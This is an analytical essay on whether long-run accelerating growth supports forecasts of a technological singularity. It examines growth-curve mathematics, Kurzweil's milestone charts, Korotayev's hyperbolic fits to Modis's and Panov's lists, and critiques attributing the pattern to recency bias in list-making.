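# Does the long history of accelerating growth support forecasts of a technological singularity?

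## The argument and the kinds of growth it depends on

The technological singularity is a predicted period of technological change so fast that people living before it can hardly foresee life after it. Forecasters who expect one usually place it in the first half of the twenty-first century and name artificial intelligence (AI) as the cause. Some argue only from the state of computing. Others argue that change has been speeding up throughout the history of the universe. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, counts two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. If the intervals between such milestones keep shrinking in the same way, they will be close to zero within decades.

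Kurzweil gave this argument its most ambitious form in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The book divides the past and future into six epochs: atoms, DNA, brains, technology, the merger of human and machine intelligence, and the spread of that intelligence throughout the universe. Each epoch uses the previous epoch's information-processing methods to create the next. Kurzweil estimates that the rate at which new fundamental techniques replace old ones doubles every decade. On that basis, he calculates that progress over the whole twentieth century equalled about twenty years of progress at the 2000 rate, and that progress over the twenty-first will equal about 20,000 years at that rate.

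Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

1. Change has accelerated over the history of the universe, of life and of human society.
2. The acceleration follows a definite mathematical curve, which forecasters can carry forward.
3. One process produces the acceleration from beginning to end.
4. Nothing will stop that process soon.
5. Its continuation is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems and capability rises rapidly.

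The date of the singularity comes from the particular curve fitted to past growth, because a process can accelerate forever without doing anything remarkable by 2045. Extending that curve into the future is justified only if whatever produced it is still at work. Kurzweil therefore treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, with one "law of accelerating returns" covering both. He grants that any single technology levels off, but argues that new ones take over and the process continues until intelligence is using nearly all the matter and energy within reach for computing. The premise about AI then removes an obvious obstacle, the limited speed of human thought, by having machines design machines.

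A reader can reject part of this argument and keep the rest. Someone who thinks the cosmic record is worthless as evidence may still expect, for unrelated reasons, that AI systems will improve AI systems. It is also possible to be impressed by ten thousand years of economic growth but expect that the next surge may come from something other than AI, or may end in collapse.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

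People were extrapolating history to a vertical line before computers existed. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, as Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's memoir *John von Neumann* (1958), written after von Neumann's death in 1957. Ulam recalls a conversation between the two mathematicians, who were friends, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. He wrote that together these made it look as though humanity were nearing "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was summarising the conversation, so the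 wording may or may not be von Neumann's. His sentence doesn't describe a growth curve, give a date or mention intelligent machines. Kurzweil quotes it as von Neumann's own and takes it to mean that progress is exponential, which Ulam did not say.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His argument doesn't depend on the history of progress, and would be just as strong if progress had been steady, or had hardly happened, until somebody built the machine.

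Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put the two ideas together. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his first publication on the subject. The essay that popularized the term was *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. In it, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but allowed for several routes: computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain.

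Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb. Vinge quotes Good's opinion that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge also gives a social reason to think that nothing will stop the process, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. If the forecast failed, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would start to level off early in the twenty-first century because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep improving it, and the runaway would never begin.

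### Three senses of one word

By about 2010, the term "technological singularity" had many meanings. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, including a shift to new forms of organisation and a crisis caused by growing complexity. Three of these meanings matter for the argument from history.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a value goes to infinity. Kurzweil's example is the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. A growth equation has a *mathematical singularity* if its value goes to infinity at a finite date. Almost nobody expects a real quantity to follow such an equation to infinity. Sandberg found few adherents of infinite progress, if any. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone who works on these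 models believes the infinity is real, and Kurzweil writes that growth rates will remain finite, though so steep as to look vertical. Modellers treat the infinite value as a sign that their equation must stop matching the world some time before the date it gives. Sandberg also warns against dismissing the technological singularity as unphysical because its name suggests infinity.

Vinge's singularity is a limit on what we can foresee, "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel an opaque wall across the future, because their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not imagine. Such a limit depends partly on the forecaster. Kurzweil compares it to a black hole's event horizon, but still claims to discern something of what lies beyond. The *technological singularity*, as defined at the outset, is a singularity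 in this sense.

Good's sense is the *intelligence explosion*. According to Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, the intelligence explosion is what people now often mean by the word.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with an equation that goes to infinity in November 2026, but the equation does not involve machines. A measure can also go to infinity without a dramatic change in what it measures. Ord gives the example of an engineer who measures a system by the average time between its failures. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at a certain task, that average goes to infinity, while the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100 per cent.

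An intelligence explosion does not require an infinite value either. Good's chain of machines could run for several generations, far exceed human ability and then level off. Machines could also overtake people without any acceleration. Sandberg describes this as a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence grows by the same amount every year, so it must eventually pass the human level. Observers who pay little attention to differences below the human range would experience the crossing as a sudden leap.

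Forecasting can fail without explosive growth. A single superhuman machine might be enough to make forecasts useless, even if it never built a successor. An equation with a mathematical singularity, meanwhile, doesn't prevent forecasting before its end date, because it gives an exact value for every day until then. A researcher who shows that such an equation fits the historical data has learned something about the pace of growth, but drawing a conclusion about AI also requires the fifth premise, which needs its own support.

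### Five kinds of growth

Much of the disagreement over the second premise concerns which curve the data follow. The simplest candidate is linear growth, which adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor each year, so its percentage growth rate and doubling time stay constant.

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses an equation that includes both as special cases. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), it takes the form

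dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of whatever is growing, t is time and s is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y turns the left-hand side into the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = s·y^B

The *growth exponent* B therefore measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. If B is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, and growth is exponential. If B is −1, the original equation reduces to dy/dt = s, which is linear growth. Values between −1 and zero give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, and growth is hyperbolic. Ord writes the same equation with a single exponent r in place of 1+B, so Ord's r = 1 corresponds to Roodman's B = 0.

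Suppose B is 1 and the quantity takes 100 years to double for the first time. Its growth rate is now proportional to its size. Once the size has doubled, the growth rate has doubled too, and the next doubling takes 50 years. The one after takes 25, then 12.5, then 6.25. The sum 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … never exceeds 200, however many terms one adds, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years and the value goes to infinity in year 200. Roodman's general solution gives the same answer. The end date for a starting size y₀ is

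t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

and with B = 1 the first doubling uses up exactly half of the time until then.

An exponential that also takes 100 years to double has only quadrupled by year 200. It grows at about 0.7 per cent a year throughout, while the hyperbola starts at 0.5 per cent, so the exponential is larger until the hyperbola catches up at year 100. An observer with rough figures from that first century could not tell which kind of growth was under way.

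A smaller growth exponent, B, postpones the date at which size becomes infinite, but the date disappears only when B falls to zero. Each doubling of size multiplies the growth rate by 2^B and divides the doubling time by the same factor. If the first doubling takes a century, size becomes infinite after about 341 years with B at 0.5, and after nearly 1,500 years with B at 0.1. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because, within this family of equations, it requires an exponent of exactly zero.

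This family omits doubly exponential growth, in which the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every century takes the values 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Its first few doubling times are roughly 100, 58, 42, 32 and 26 years. They keep shrinking, but too slowly to add up to a finite total, so the quantity is finite at every date. Ord obtains this curve from the equation dy/dt = y·log(y), which lies in a narrow zone between the exponential and the hyperbolic. Kurzweil claims that information technology shows "double" exponential growth because cheaper computing attracts more money into improving it. Roodman points out that the demographer Ronald Lee's model of population and technology also produces double exponentials, and so never reaches a singularity.

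A rising growth rate is not enough to establish a mathematical singularity. Ord imagines a measure of AI capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after. This growth would be explosive in a practical sense, but if the pattern continued, the measure would still be finite in every future month.

The logistic curve, or S-curve, has a ceiling. Its equation is that of exponential growth with a braking term:

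dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/K)

K is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. When y is 1 per cent of K, the growth rate is only 1 per cent below k, and the curve looks exponential. The yearly increase is largest at the inflection point, where y is half of K, and shrinks after that. Sandberg applies the equation to knowledge, assuming that the universe holds a finite number of useful facts and that the remaining ones get harder to find. Hyperbolic growth can level off at a ceiling in the same way, and Ord suggests a similar term to slow it.

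The table compares the five growth curves. Each starts at 2 and reaches 4 in year 100, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| | Year 0 | Year 100 | Year 150 | Year 190 | Year 199 | Year 200 | Year 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6 | 8 |
| Logistic | 2 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Exponential | 2 | 4 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 | 16 |
| Doubly exponential | 2 | 4 | 7.1 | 13.3 | 15.7 | 16 | 256 |
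| Hyperbolic | 2 | 4 | 8 | 40 | 400 | infinite | none |

### The same curve on different axes

Writers on both sides of the dispute appeal to graphs, and the meaning of a straight line on a graph depends on how the axes are scaled. On ordinary axes, each step adds a fixed amount. A semi-log plot has an ordinary time axis, but each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor, usually ten. A log-log plot uses this multiplying scale on both axes. In log-log plots of long-run growth, the horizontal axis shows the time remaining until a chosen end date, with 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years equally spaced.

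| | Ordinary axes | Semi-log axes | Log-log axes, counting back from an end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Straight | Rises, ever less steeply | Levels off |
| Exponential | Bends upward | Straight | Levels off |
| Doubly exponential | Bends upward more sharply | Bends upward | Levels off |
| Hyperbolic | Bends upward to a vertical wall | Bends upward to a vertical wall | Straight, if the end date is right |
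| Logistic | S-shaped | Nearly straight, then levels off | Levels off |

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) plots the same data in all three ways. The data are estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. On ordinary axes, they look flat for millennia and then nearly vertical, which is consistent with several of the curves above. On semi-log axes, the points bend upward and fit a straight line badly, so steady exponential growth describes the whole period poorly. On log-log axes, with time counted back from 2047, the points lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it.

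A hyperbola is a straight line on a log-log plot because its size is a fixed power of the time remaining. In the worked example, the quantity is 40 with ten years to go and 400 with one year to go, so it is ten times as large when a tenth of the time remains. An exponential flattens near the end date because the plot gives the period from ten years before that date to one year before it as much space as the period from 10,000 years before to 1,000. A quantity that doubles once a century barely grows in ten years, so that part of its curve looks flat.

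Drawing a log-log plot of this kind requires choosing an end date, and the choice affects the shape of the curve. A true hyperbola flattens near the right-hand edge if the date is too early and steepens if it is too late. Roodman used 2047, the median year in which his statistical model of the same data reaches infinity. Kurzweil's best-known chart also has two logarithmic axes, but it plots the time until the next milestone against time before the present, so a straight line there shows shrinking intervals rather than a growing quantity.

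Ordinary axes also mislead, because they make an exponential appear to turn upward at a particular point. Kurzweil calls the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve", and places the present close to it. But the position of the turn depends on the length of the graph. Something that doubles every year appears to turn upward around year seven on a ten-year graph and around year seventeen on a twenty-year graph. On semi-log axes the turn disappears, because an exponential's growth rate is constant.

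Some measures are already logarithmic. The Elo rating of a chess player or program is in effect the logarithm of its odds of winning. Ord observes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means that their odds against a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and neither scale is obviously the natural one. Taking the logarithm can turn an exponential into a straight line, but it cannot remove a mathematical singularity of this kind, because if a quantity grows past every limit before a certain date, so does its logarithm.

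## Lists of milestones from the first stars to the internet

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that the intervals shrink because each stage of evolution supplies the tools for the next. In his account, DNA gave early life a digital record of its evolutionary experiments, which made later experiments faster. The Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms over 500 million years ago, settled the basic body plans, after which organs such as the brain could develop rapidly. Engineers now use computers to design the next generation of computers. He considers technology a continuation of biological evolution because people, too, keep a record of each stage and build on it.

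The extra spending that cheaper computing attracts adds another loop. Kurzweil assumes that the computing power a dollar buys, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers. That knowledge in turn accumulates in proportion to all the computing in use, which is V multiplied by total spending, N. Together the two assumptions give

dV/dt = k·N·V

where k is a constant. The growth rate of V is therefore k·N. With constant spending, V grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and V follows a doubly exponential curve. Kurzweil compared the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001.

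No single technology can keep this up. A *paradigm*, in Kurzweil's usage, is one method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, and each paradigm follows its own S-curve. By 2001 computing had gone through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. Suppose each method improves computing a thousandfold before it levels off. Five methods in a row would then improve it by a factor of a million billion, and on a semi-log plot their S-curves would join into a rising line with ripples. If each method takes less time than the one before, the line bends upward.

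Critics of such extrapolations often cite rabbits in Australia, which multiplied exponentially only until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process has no fixed stock of resources because it draws on the tools it has already made and on the variety of its surroundings, which comes from mutations in biology and changing markets in technology. Physics limits the amount of computation that matter and energy can perform, but Kurzweil estimates that technology will not come near that limit this century.

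Kurzweil has varied the scope of the law. In 2001 he applied it to "any true evolutionary process". The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that American economic output, among other things, had stopped growing exponentially. Kurzweil replied in the same volume that output and population are not information technologies and have nothing to do with his thesis, which concerns the capacity and price-performance of information technology. This narrower law is easier to test, but it doesn't cover the first mammals or the invention of agriculture, so a curve that begins with the first stars needs the 2001 version.

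### The Countdown to Singularity chart

Kurzweil's main evidence for the broad version is a log-log chart titled "Countdown to Singularity", which shows the time to the next milestone on its vertical axis. The milestones run from the origin of life through the Cambrian explosion, upright walking, agriculture and printing to the personal computer, and the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Another version of the chart uses a linear scale for the past, which puts almost everything since the first apes in a vertical drop at the right-hand edge.

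Because selective choice of events can produce a straight line, Kurzweil added a chart that combines fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists disagree about events and dates, so the points are more scattered, but they still follow a straight line. However, thirteen of the lists had been collected by Modis for a 2002 paper and another is a later list of his own, so the fifteen are less independent than they appear. Another chart in the book, "Canonical Milestones", condenses the same thirteen lists into one.

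Kurzweil sets the book's date for the singularity, 2045, in a chapter on the computing capacity of the human brain, and the date does not come from these charts. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Andrey Korotayev (2018) points out that Kurzweil never tried to extend the milestone curve mathematically. Korotayev, who builds mathematical models of long-run history in Moscow, tried to do so. The sources behind the original Countdown chart could not be traced, so he used Modis's milestones and a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov.

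### How Modis and Panov made their lists

Modis's first list, which had 20 entries, came out of a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice might be biased, so for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) Modis gathered twelve lists by other people. Most were timelines made for museums, encyclopaedias, courses or books. The biochemist Paul Boyer supplied one when asked for the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. Modis wrote the thirteenth list, partly because the others had so little on the twentieth century.

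The lists contain 302 dates in total. Modis sorted these into time intervals that grow logarithmically wider towards the past, with widths chosen so that each interval contained one cluster of dates. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of a "canonical" milestone, which produced 28 milestones, or 27 without the Big Bang. A canonical date generally averages several events, which is why the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs is dated about ten million years too late. The two most recent milestones, in 1950 and 1995, are based only on Modis's own list.

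Modis wanted to measure complexity. He assumed that all the milestones are equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is therefore inversely proportional to that time, so a milestone followed by a gap of 500 years adds twice as much as one followed by a gap of 1,000. Apart from the choice of units, the added complexity is the *milestone rate*, which is one divided by the time until the next milestone.

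In Moscow in November 2003, Panov presented a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. According to Korotayev, who corresponded with both Panov and Modis, neither knew of the other's project, and Panov first read Modis's paper in 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Their bibliographies share no titles. All of Modis's sources are in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 are works by Russian scientists or Russian translations of Western works.

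The table gives a selection from both lists. Modis counts back from the year 2000.

| Modis | Panov |
|---|---|
| Milky Way, first stars: 10 billion years ago | No entry |
| Origin of life: 4 billion | Origin of life: 4 billion years ago |
| First complex cells, oxygen in the air: 2 billion | Oxygen crisis: 1.5 billion |
| Cambrian explosion: 430 million | Cambrian explosion: 510–590 million |
| First flowering plants: 139 million | No entry |
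| First stone tools: 2.2 million | First stone tools: 1.6–2 million |
| Agriculture: 11,000 | Agriculture: 9,000–12,000 |
| Fall of Rome, Muslim conquests, the number zero: 1,440 | Start of the Middle Ages: 400–630 CE |
| Renaissance, printing: 539 | Printing, manufacture: 1450–1550 |
| Steam engine, political revolutions: 225 | Steam and electricity: 1830–1840 |
| Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes: 100 | No entry |
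| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy: 50 | Information revolution: 1950 |
| Internet, human genome: 5 | End of the Communist bloc, global information: 1991 |

Korotayev found only one milestone with the same name and date on both Modis's and Panov's lists, the origin of life. Both lists have a milestone in 1950 but describe it differently. Their dates for the Cambrian explosion differ by at least 80 million years. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. The labels also differ between versions of Modis's list. The version Korotayev used puts agriculture at 11,000 years ago and techniques for starting fire at 19,200, while the table in Modis's 2012 chapter swaps the two dates. The swap doesn't change the curve, which is calculated only from the dates.

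Panov's later starting point avoids the claim that change has accelerated since the Big Bang, which even sympathetic writers do not believe. Akop Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, puts the switch from slowing down to speeding up at about 10 billion years ago, after exploding stars had scattered the first heavy elements. Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, separate two "arms" of evolution: the formation of galaxies, stars and planets, which decelerated, and the line of life and humanity, which accelerated. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, also treats the cosmic slowdown as a separate pattern. Modis's dates give limited support for an early slowdown, since the gap from the Big Bang to the Milky Way is 5.5 billion years and the next gap, from the Milky Way to life, is slightly longer.

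### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev first replaced the gap between milestones on Kurzweil's vertical axis with its reciprocal, the milestone rate, as Panov had done. On Modis's list, for instance, the milestone for democracy, city-states and the Buddha is 2,437 years old, and the next, which includes the fall of Rome, is 1,440 years old. The gap is 997 years, so the rate is 1/997 per year, or about one milestone per thousand years.

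The next step was to measure time backwards from an end date and to fit a power law:

y = C / x^β

Here y is the milestone rate, x is the number of years left until the end date, and C and β are constants. Korotayev estimated the end date by least squares, choosing the date that gave the smallest total of squared differences between the curve and the points. He got almost the same curve for both lists. R² is the share of the variation in the rates that the curve accounts for.

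| | C | β | End date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's list | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov's list | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

Since β is so close to 1, Korotayev drops it. The milestone rate in year t is then 2.054/(2029 − t) for Modis's list and about 1.9/(2027 − t) for Panov's.

In 29 CE, two thousand years before the end date, Modis's formula gives a rate of 2.054/2,000, or one milestone every 974 years. Two million years before the end date, the rate is 2.054/2,000,000, or one every 974,000 years. The corresponding intervals in Panov's formula are 1,050 years and 1.05 million years. At any point on the curve, going a thousand times as far back from the end date makes milestones a thousand times less frequent.

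The formula is less precise than its R² of 0.999 suggests. After the first stone tools, Modis's list has a gap of 1.6 million years where the formula gives 1.1 million. The formula comes within a factor of about 1.5 of every gap in the list. That is a good fit for such a simple equation, but R² is close to 1 mainly because the gaps range from 6 billion years down to 45 years, so an error of 50 per cent barely lowers it. The numerator also depends on which point in each gap the rate is assigned to. Korotayev uses the start. Alexey Fomin, whose calculations Korotayev reports, used the middle for Panov's series and got a numerator closer to 1 than to 2.

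The shape of the curve is more secure. According to the formula, the milestone rate took 1.8 billion years to rise tenfold between 2 billion and 200 million years ago. The next tenfold rise took 180 million years and the one after that 18 million. An exponential needs the same time for every tenfold rise, so it cannot come close to this series. The simplified formula is the solution of

dy/dt = y²/C

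which is Roodman's growth equation with a growth exponent, B, of exactly 1. When the milestone rate doubles, the speed at which it is rising quadruples. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a later version of the analysis, finds this puzzling, because Kurzweil's own book prints a graph of 1/x to explain mathematical singularities a few pages after the Countdown chart, and the milestones follow that very curve.

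"Exponential" is correct in one sense, because the gaps between milestones shrink exponentially with each milestone if every gap is the same fraction of the one before. Modis fitted such a curve against milestone number rather than date, and each gap came out at a little under half the length of the last. Extended from 2000, the curve gives gaps of 13.4 years, then 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. However far the series runs, the gaps add up to less than 26 years. The pattern is therefore hyperbolic when measured in years, since the shrinking doubling times of a hyperbola also add up to a finite total.

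The difference matters most for the future. If the rate of paradigm shifts kept doubling every decade, as Kurzweil estimates, the rate in 2045 would be about 23 times the rate in 2000, a large but finite increase. The hyperbola for Modis's list also doubles the rate between 2009 and 2019, but its next doubling takes only five years, and the rate becomes infinite in 2029. Korotayev does not expect this to happen and interprets the end date as a sign that change will begin to slow. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) also forecasts a slowdown.

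### The case from two independent lists

Korotayev admits to having had "serious doubts" about both lists at first, and many complaints about how the milestones were chosen, described and dated. Korotayev's view changed because the two fits agreed.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If a milestone list merely records its author's taste, two authors with different training, sources and tastes ought to produce different curves. Modis and Panov agree on few entries and divide the same eras into different numbers of steps. Neither fitted Korotayev's equation, so neither could have adjusted his dates to suit it. Yet the exponents differ by less than 1 per cent, the constants by less than 10 per cent and the end dates by two years. A real acceleration, which the two men sampled at different points, would explain this. On this view, their disagreement over individual events strengthens the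 case. One equation also fits both the biological and human parts of each list, which adds support because nothing in the method forces the two parts to follow the same curve.

Nazaretyan goes further and claims that the economist Graeme Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil independently discovered the same law, and that their calculations point to the mid-twenty-first century. Korotayev rejects this. Snooks did not calculate a singularity date, which leaves two independent lists, Panov's and Kurzweil's. Kurzweil made no formal extrapolation, and Panov's own calculation gave 2004.

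Panov's figure of 2004 also shows how much the end date depends on the method. Panov assumed that each phase of evolution is shorter than the last by a constant factor, α. If T is the whole time since life began, the time left at milestone number n is

T / α^n

and the best value of α was 2.67. Korotayev's power law describes the same kind of acceleration, but for essentially the same list it puts the end date 23 years later.

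The agreement between 2027 and 2029 is therefore weaker evidence than the agreement on the exponent. Moving the end date by twenty years makes no visible difference to the fit for milestones more than a few centuries old, so only the last few milestones determine the date. The two lists happen to be nearly identical for this period. Both have a milestone in 1950, and the next comes 45 years later in Modis's list and 41 years later in Panov's, so they would give similar end dates even if they disagreed about everything before the Renaissance.

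Korotayev notes two more matches, but neither adds much. Kurzweil had recently also named 2029, but as the year when people would stop dying of old age. Von Foerster's equation for world population gives an infinite population in 2026, but Korotayev attributes the closeness of the dates largely to coincidence, even though he argues that population and the milestone rate are connected. The use of separate sources makes copying an unlikely explanation for the similar exponents, but a bias that both authors share, such as knowing the recent past in more detail, could still explain them.

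## Whether the milestone curve is an effect of how the lists are made

People know more about recent events than about distant ones. If milestone lists share this bias, they will include fewer events the further back they go, even if the pace of change never varied, and the gaps between milestones will seem to shrink towards the year each list was compiled. Korotayev's hyperbola would then describe how people make lists, and we could learn little from it about the universe.

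In *A Cute Gimmick* (Technology Liberation Front, 2006), a blogger who had just started Kurzweil's book imagined drawing the Countdown chart in 1906. The entries might have been printing (450 years earlier), the steam engine (200), the railway (100), the telegraph (70), the telephone (30) and radio (12). The blogger joked that humans must have been due to transcend biology around 1945. The gaps shrink faster than that date implies, and a hyperbola fitted to the six dates goes to infinity in about 1914. The blogger could also name only about a dozen events from the first thousand years CE, but did not think that so few had happened.

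The gaps between milestones also depend partly on how many inventions an author groups into each one. Kurzweil's chart counts the telephone, electricity and radio as one milestone. Listed separately, about 15 years apart, they would break the chart's straight line. The blogger thought one could argue that major inventions have arrived fairly steadily since the Industrial Revolution, one every 15 to 20 years.

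In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that history converges but doubted his own argument. He took 2040 as the end date and 80 years as a lifetime. He placed the spread of modern humans from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, the bow and arrow 256, agriculture 128 and writing 64. The series continues down to the first commercial computers at one lifetime and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. Each entry halves the time left until 2040, with an error that Schmidhuber put at not much more than 10 per cent. He told readers to be wary of the list because he would be 77 in 2040, very much wanted to see the end date, and might have noticed only the patterns that suited him.

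Schmidhuber suggested that a historian in 1525 could have found the same pattern. Western printing dated from about 1444, Columbus's voyage came 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, they would shrink to zero in about 1540. Schmidhuber asked whether the way individuals and history books remember the past might produce such patterns. If people give equal space to periods that double in length going back in time, the events of two to four lifetimes ago get as much space as those of four to eight. Important events would then seem to speed up towards the present in every age, which might explain why people have kept predicting that the end is near. He offered this as a conjecture and did not measure anyone's memory or count pages in textbooks.

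### Extending the chart to the present

Kevin Drum, writing in the *Washington Monthly* in 2005, agreed with Kurzweil about the future of AI but complained that the line on the Countdown chart stopped about thirty years earlier. When he extended it to the month before he wrote, it implied that inventions on the scale of the computer should be arriving about a week apart.

Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot, because its time axis cannot run into the future. He said he meant the plot only to show that change had accelerated in the past. A forecast would need an ordinary time axis, he said, and he pointed to another of his charts, which shows how long communication technologies from the telephone to the mobile phone took to reach mass use.

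The writer Kevin Kelly generalised Drum's point in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, the singularity would have appeared in 1800, and that a chart drawn when radio was invented or when the first cities appeared would also have shown it at the time of drawing. Kelly thought ordinary axes had the same problem, because an exponential seems to turn vertical wherever the graph ends. He concluded that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer.

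In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same at every point, but argued that its consequences differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Three doublings a decade later, from 10 million nodes to 80 million, look identical on a semi-log plot but had far greater effects. This is a good argument about computer networks, whose nodes can be counted, but it doesn't help the milestone chart, which has no independent count of anything.

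Drum gets a one-week interval because the chart's horizontal axis counts back from its own present, and the line puts the gap after each milestone at roughly half the time since that milestone. Whatever year someone draws the chart, a milestone two weeks before the present would therefore be followed by another about a week later. Korotayev's formula for Modis's list has a fixed end date instead. It gives one milestone every 111 years in 1800 and one every 12 years in 2005, so Franklin would not have found the end to be near. Kelly's argument therefore fails against that curve, as does Kurzweil's rule against extending the line.

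The recency objection still applies to Kurzweil's more modest claim that the charts show acceleration in the past. If authors list fewer events from earlier periods because they know or care less about them, the charts cannot establish that any acceleration occurred.

Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later and still called the singularity an illusion. A reader objected that a sudden reorganisation of society doesn't depend on the rate of change. In a comment under the repost, Kelly conceded that he had conflated two meanings of "singularity" and that such a transition could come any day. His concession is about what could happen in the future, so it doesn't support the milestone curve.

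### Halving the time left

Korotayev's curve follows from a very simple rule for spacing dates. Let x be the time between a milestone and the end date, and suppose that by the next milestone a fixed fraction q of that time is left. The gap between the two milestones is then x − qx, so the milestone rate y is:

y = 1 / ((1 − q)·x)

This is exactly the fitted power law, with an exponent of 1 and a constant C equal to 1/(1 − q). If the time left halves at each milestone, C is 2. The fitted C is 2.054 for Modis and about 1.9 for Panov, which correspond to q = 0.51 and q = 0.47. Schmidhuber's list follows the same formula with an end date of 2040.

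*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, reached the same result from the way people draw timelines. An author who wants to fit billions of years and the recent past on one page will naturally use a logarithmic scale. If the author then spaces events evenly along the page, the logarithms of successive dates differ by a constant amount. The ratio between successive dates is therefore constant, and each gap between events is a fixed share of the time before the present. On ordinary axes, the blogger's straight-line fit to Modis's data had an R² of 0.7, much lower than Korotayev's 0.999.

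The rule also explains why the end date falls a few decades after the list. If each milestone halves the time left, the time from the last entry to the end equals the gap between the last two entries. Any list whose latest entries are a few decades apart will therefore put the end a few decades after the last one. Modis's last gap of 45 years puts the end in 2040, and Panov's of 41 years puts it in 2032. Korotayev's least-squares fits give slightly earlier dates because they also use the older milestones.

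The constant C mostly reflects the length of the list. Modis's milestones cover about eight and a half powers of ten, measured in years before the end date. If milestones were evenly spaced over that range on a logarithmic scale, a list of 20 would give a C of 1.6, a list of 27 would give 1.9 and a list of 50 would give 3.0. Modis, who listed 27 milestones, and Panov, who listed 20, got similar constants mainly because both chose to list a couple of dozen.

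### Ten dates from the digits of pi

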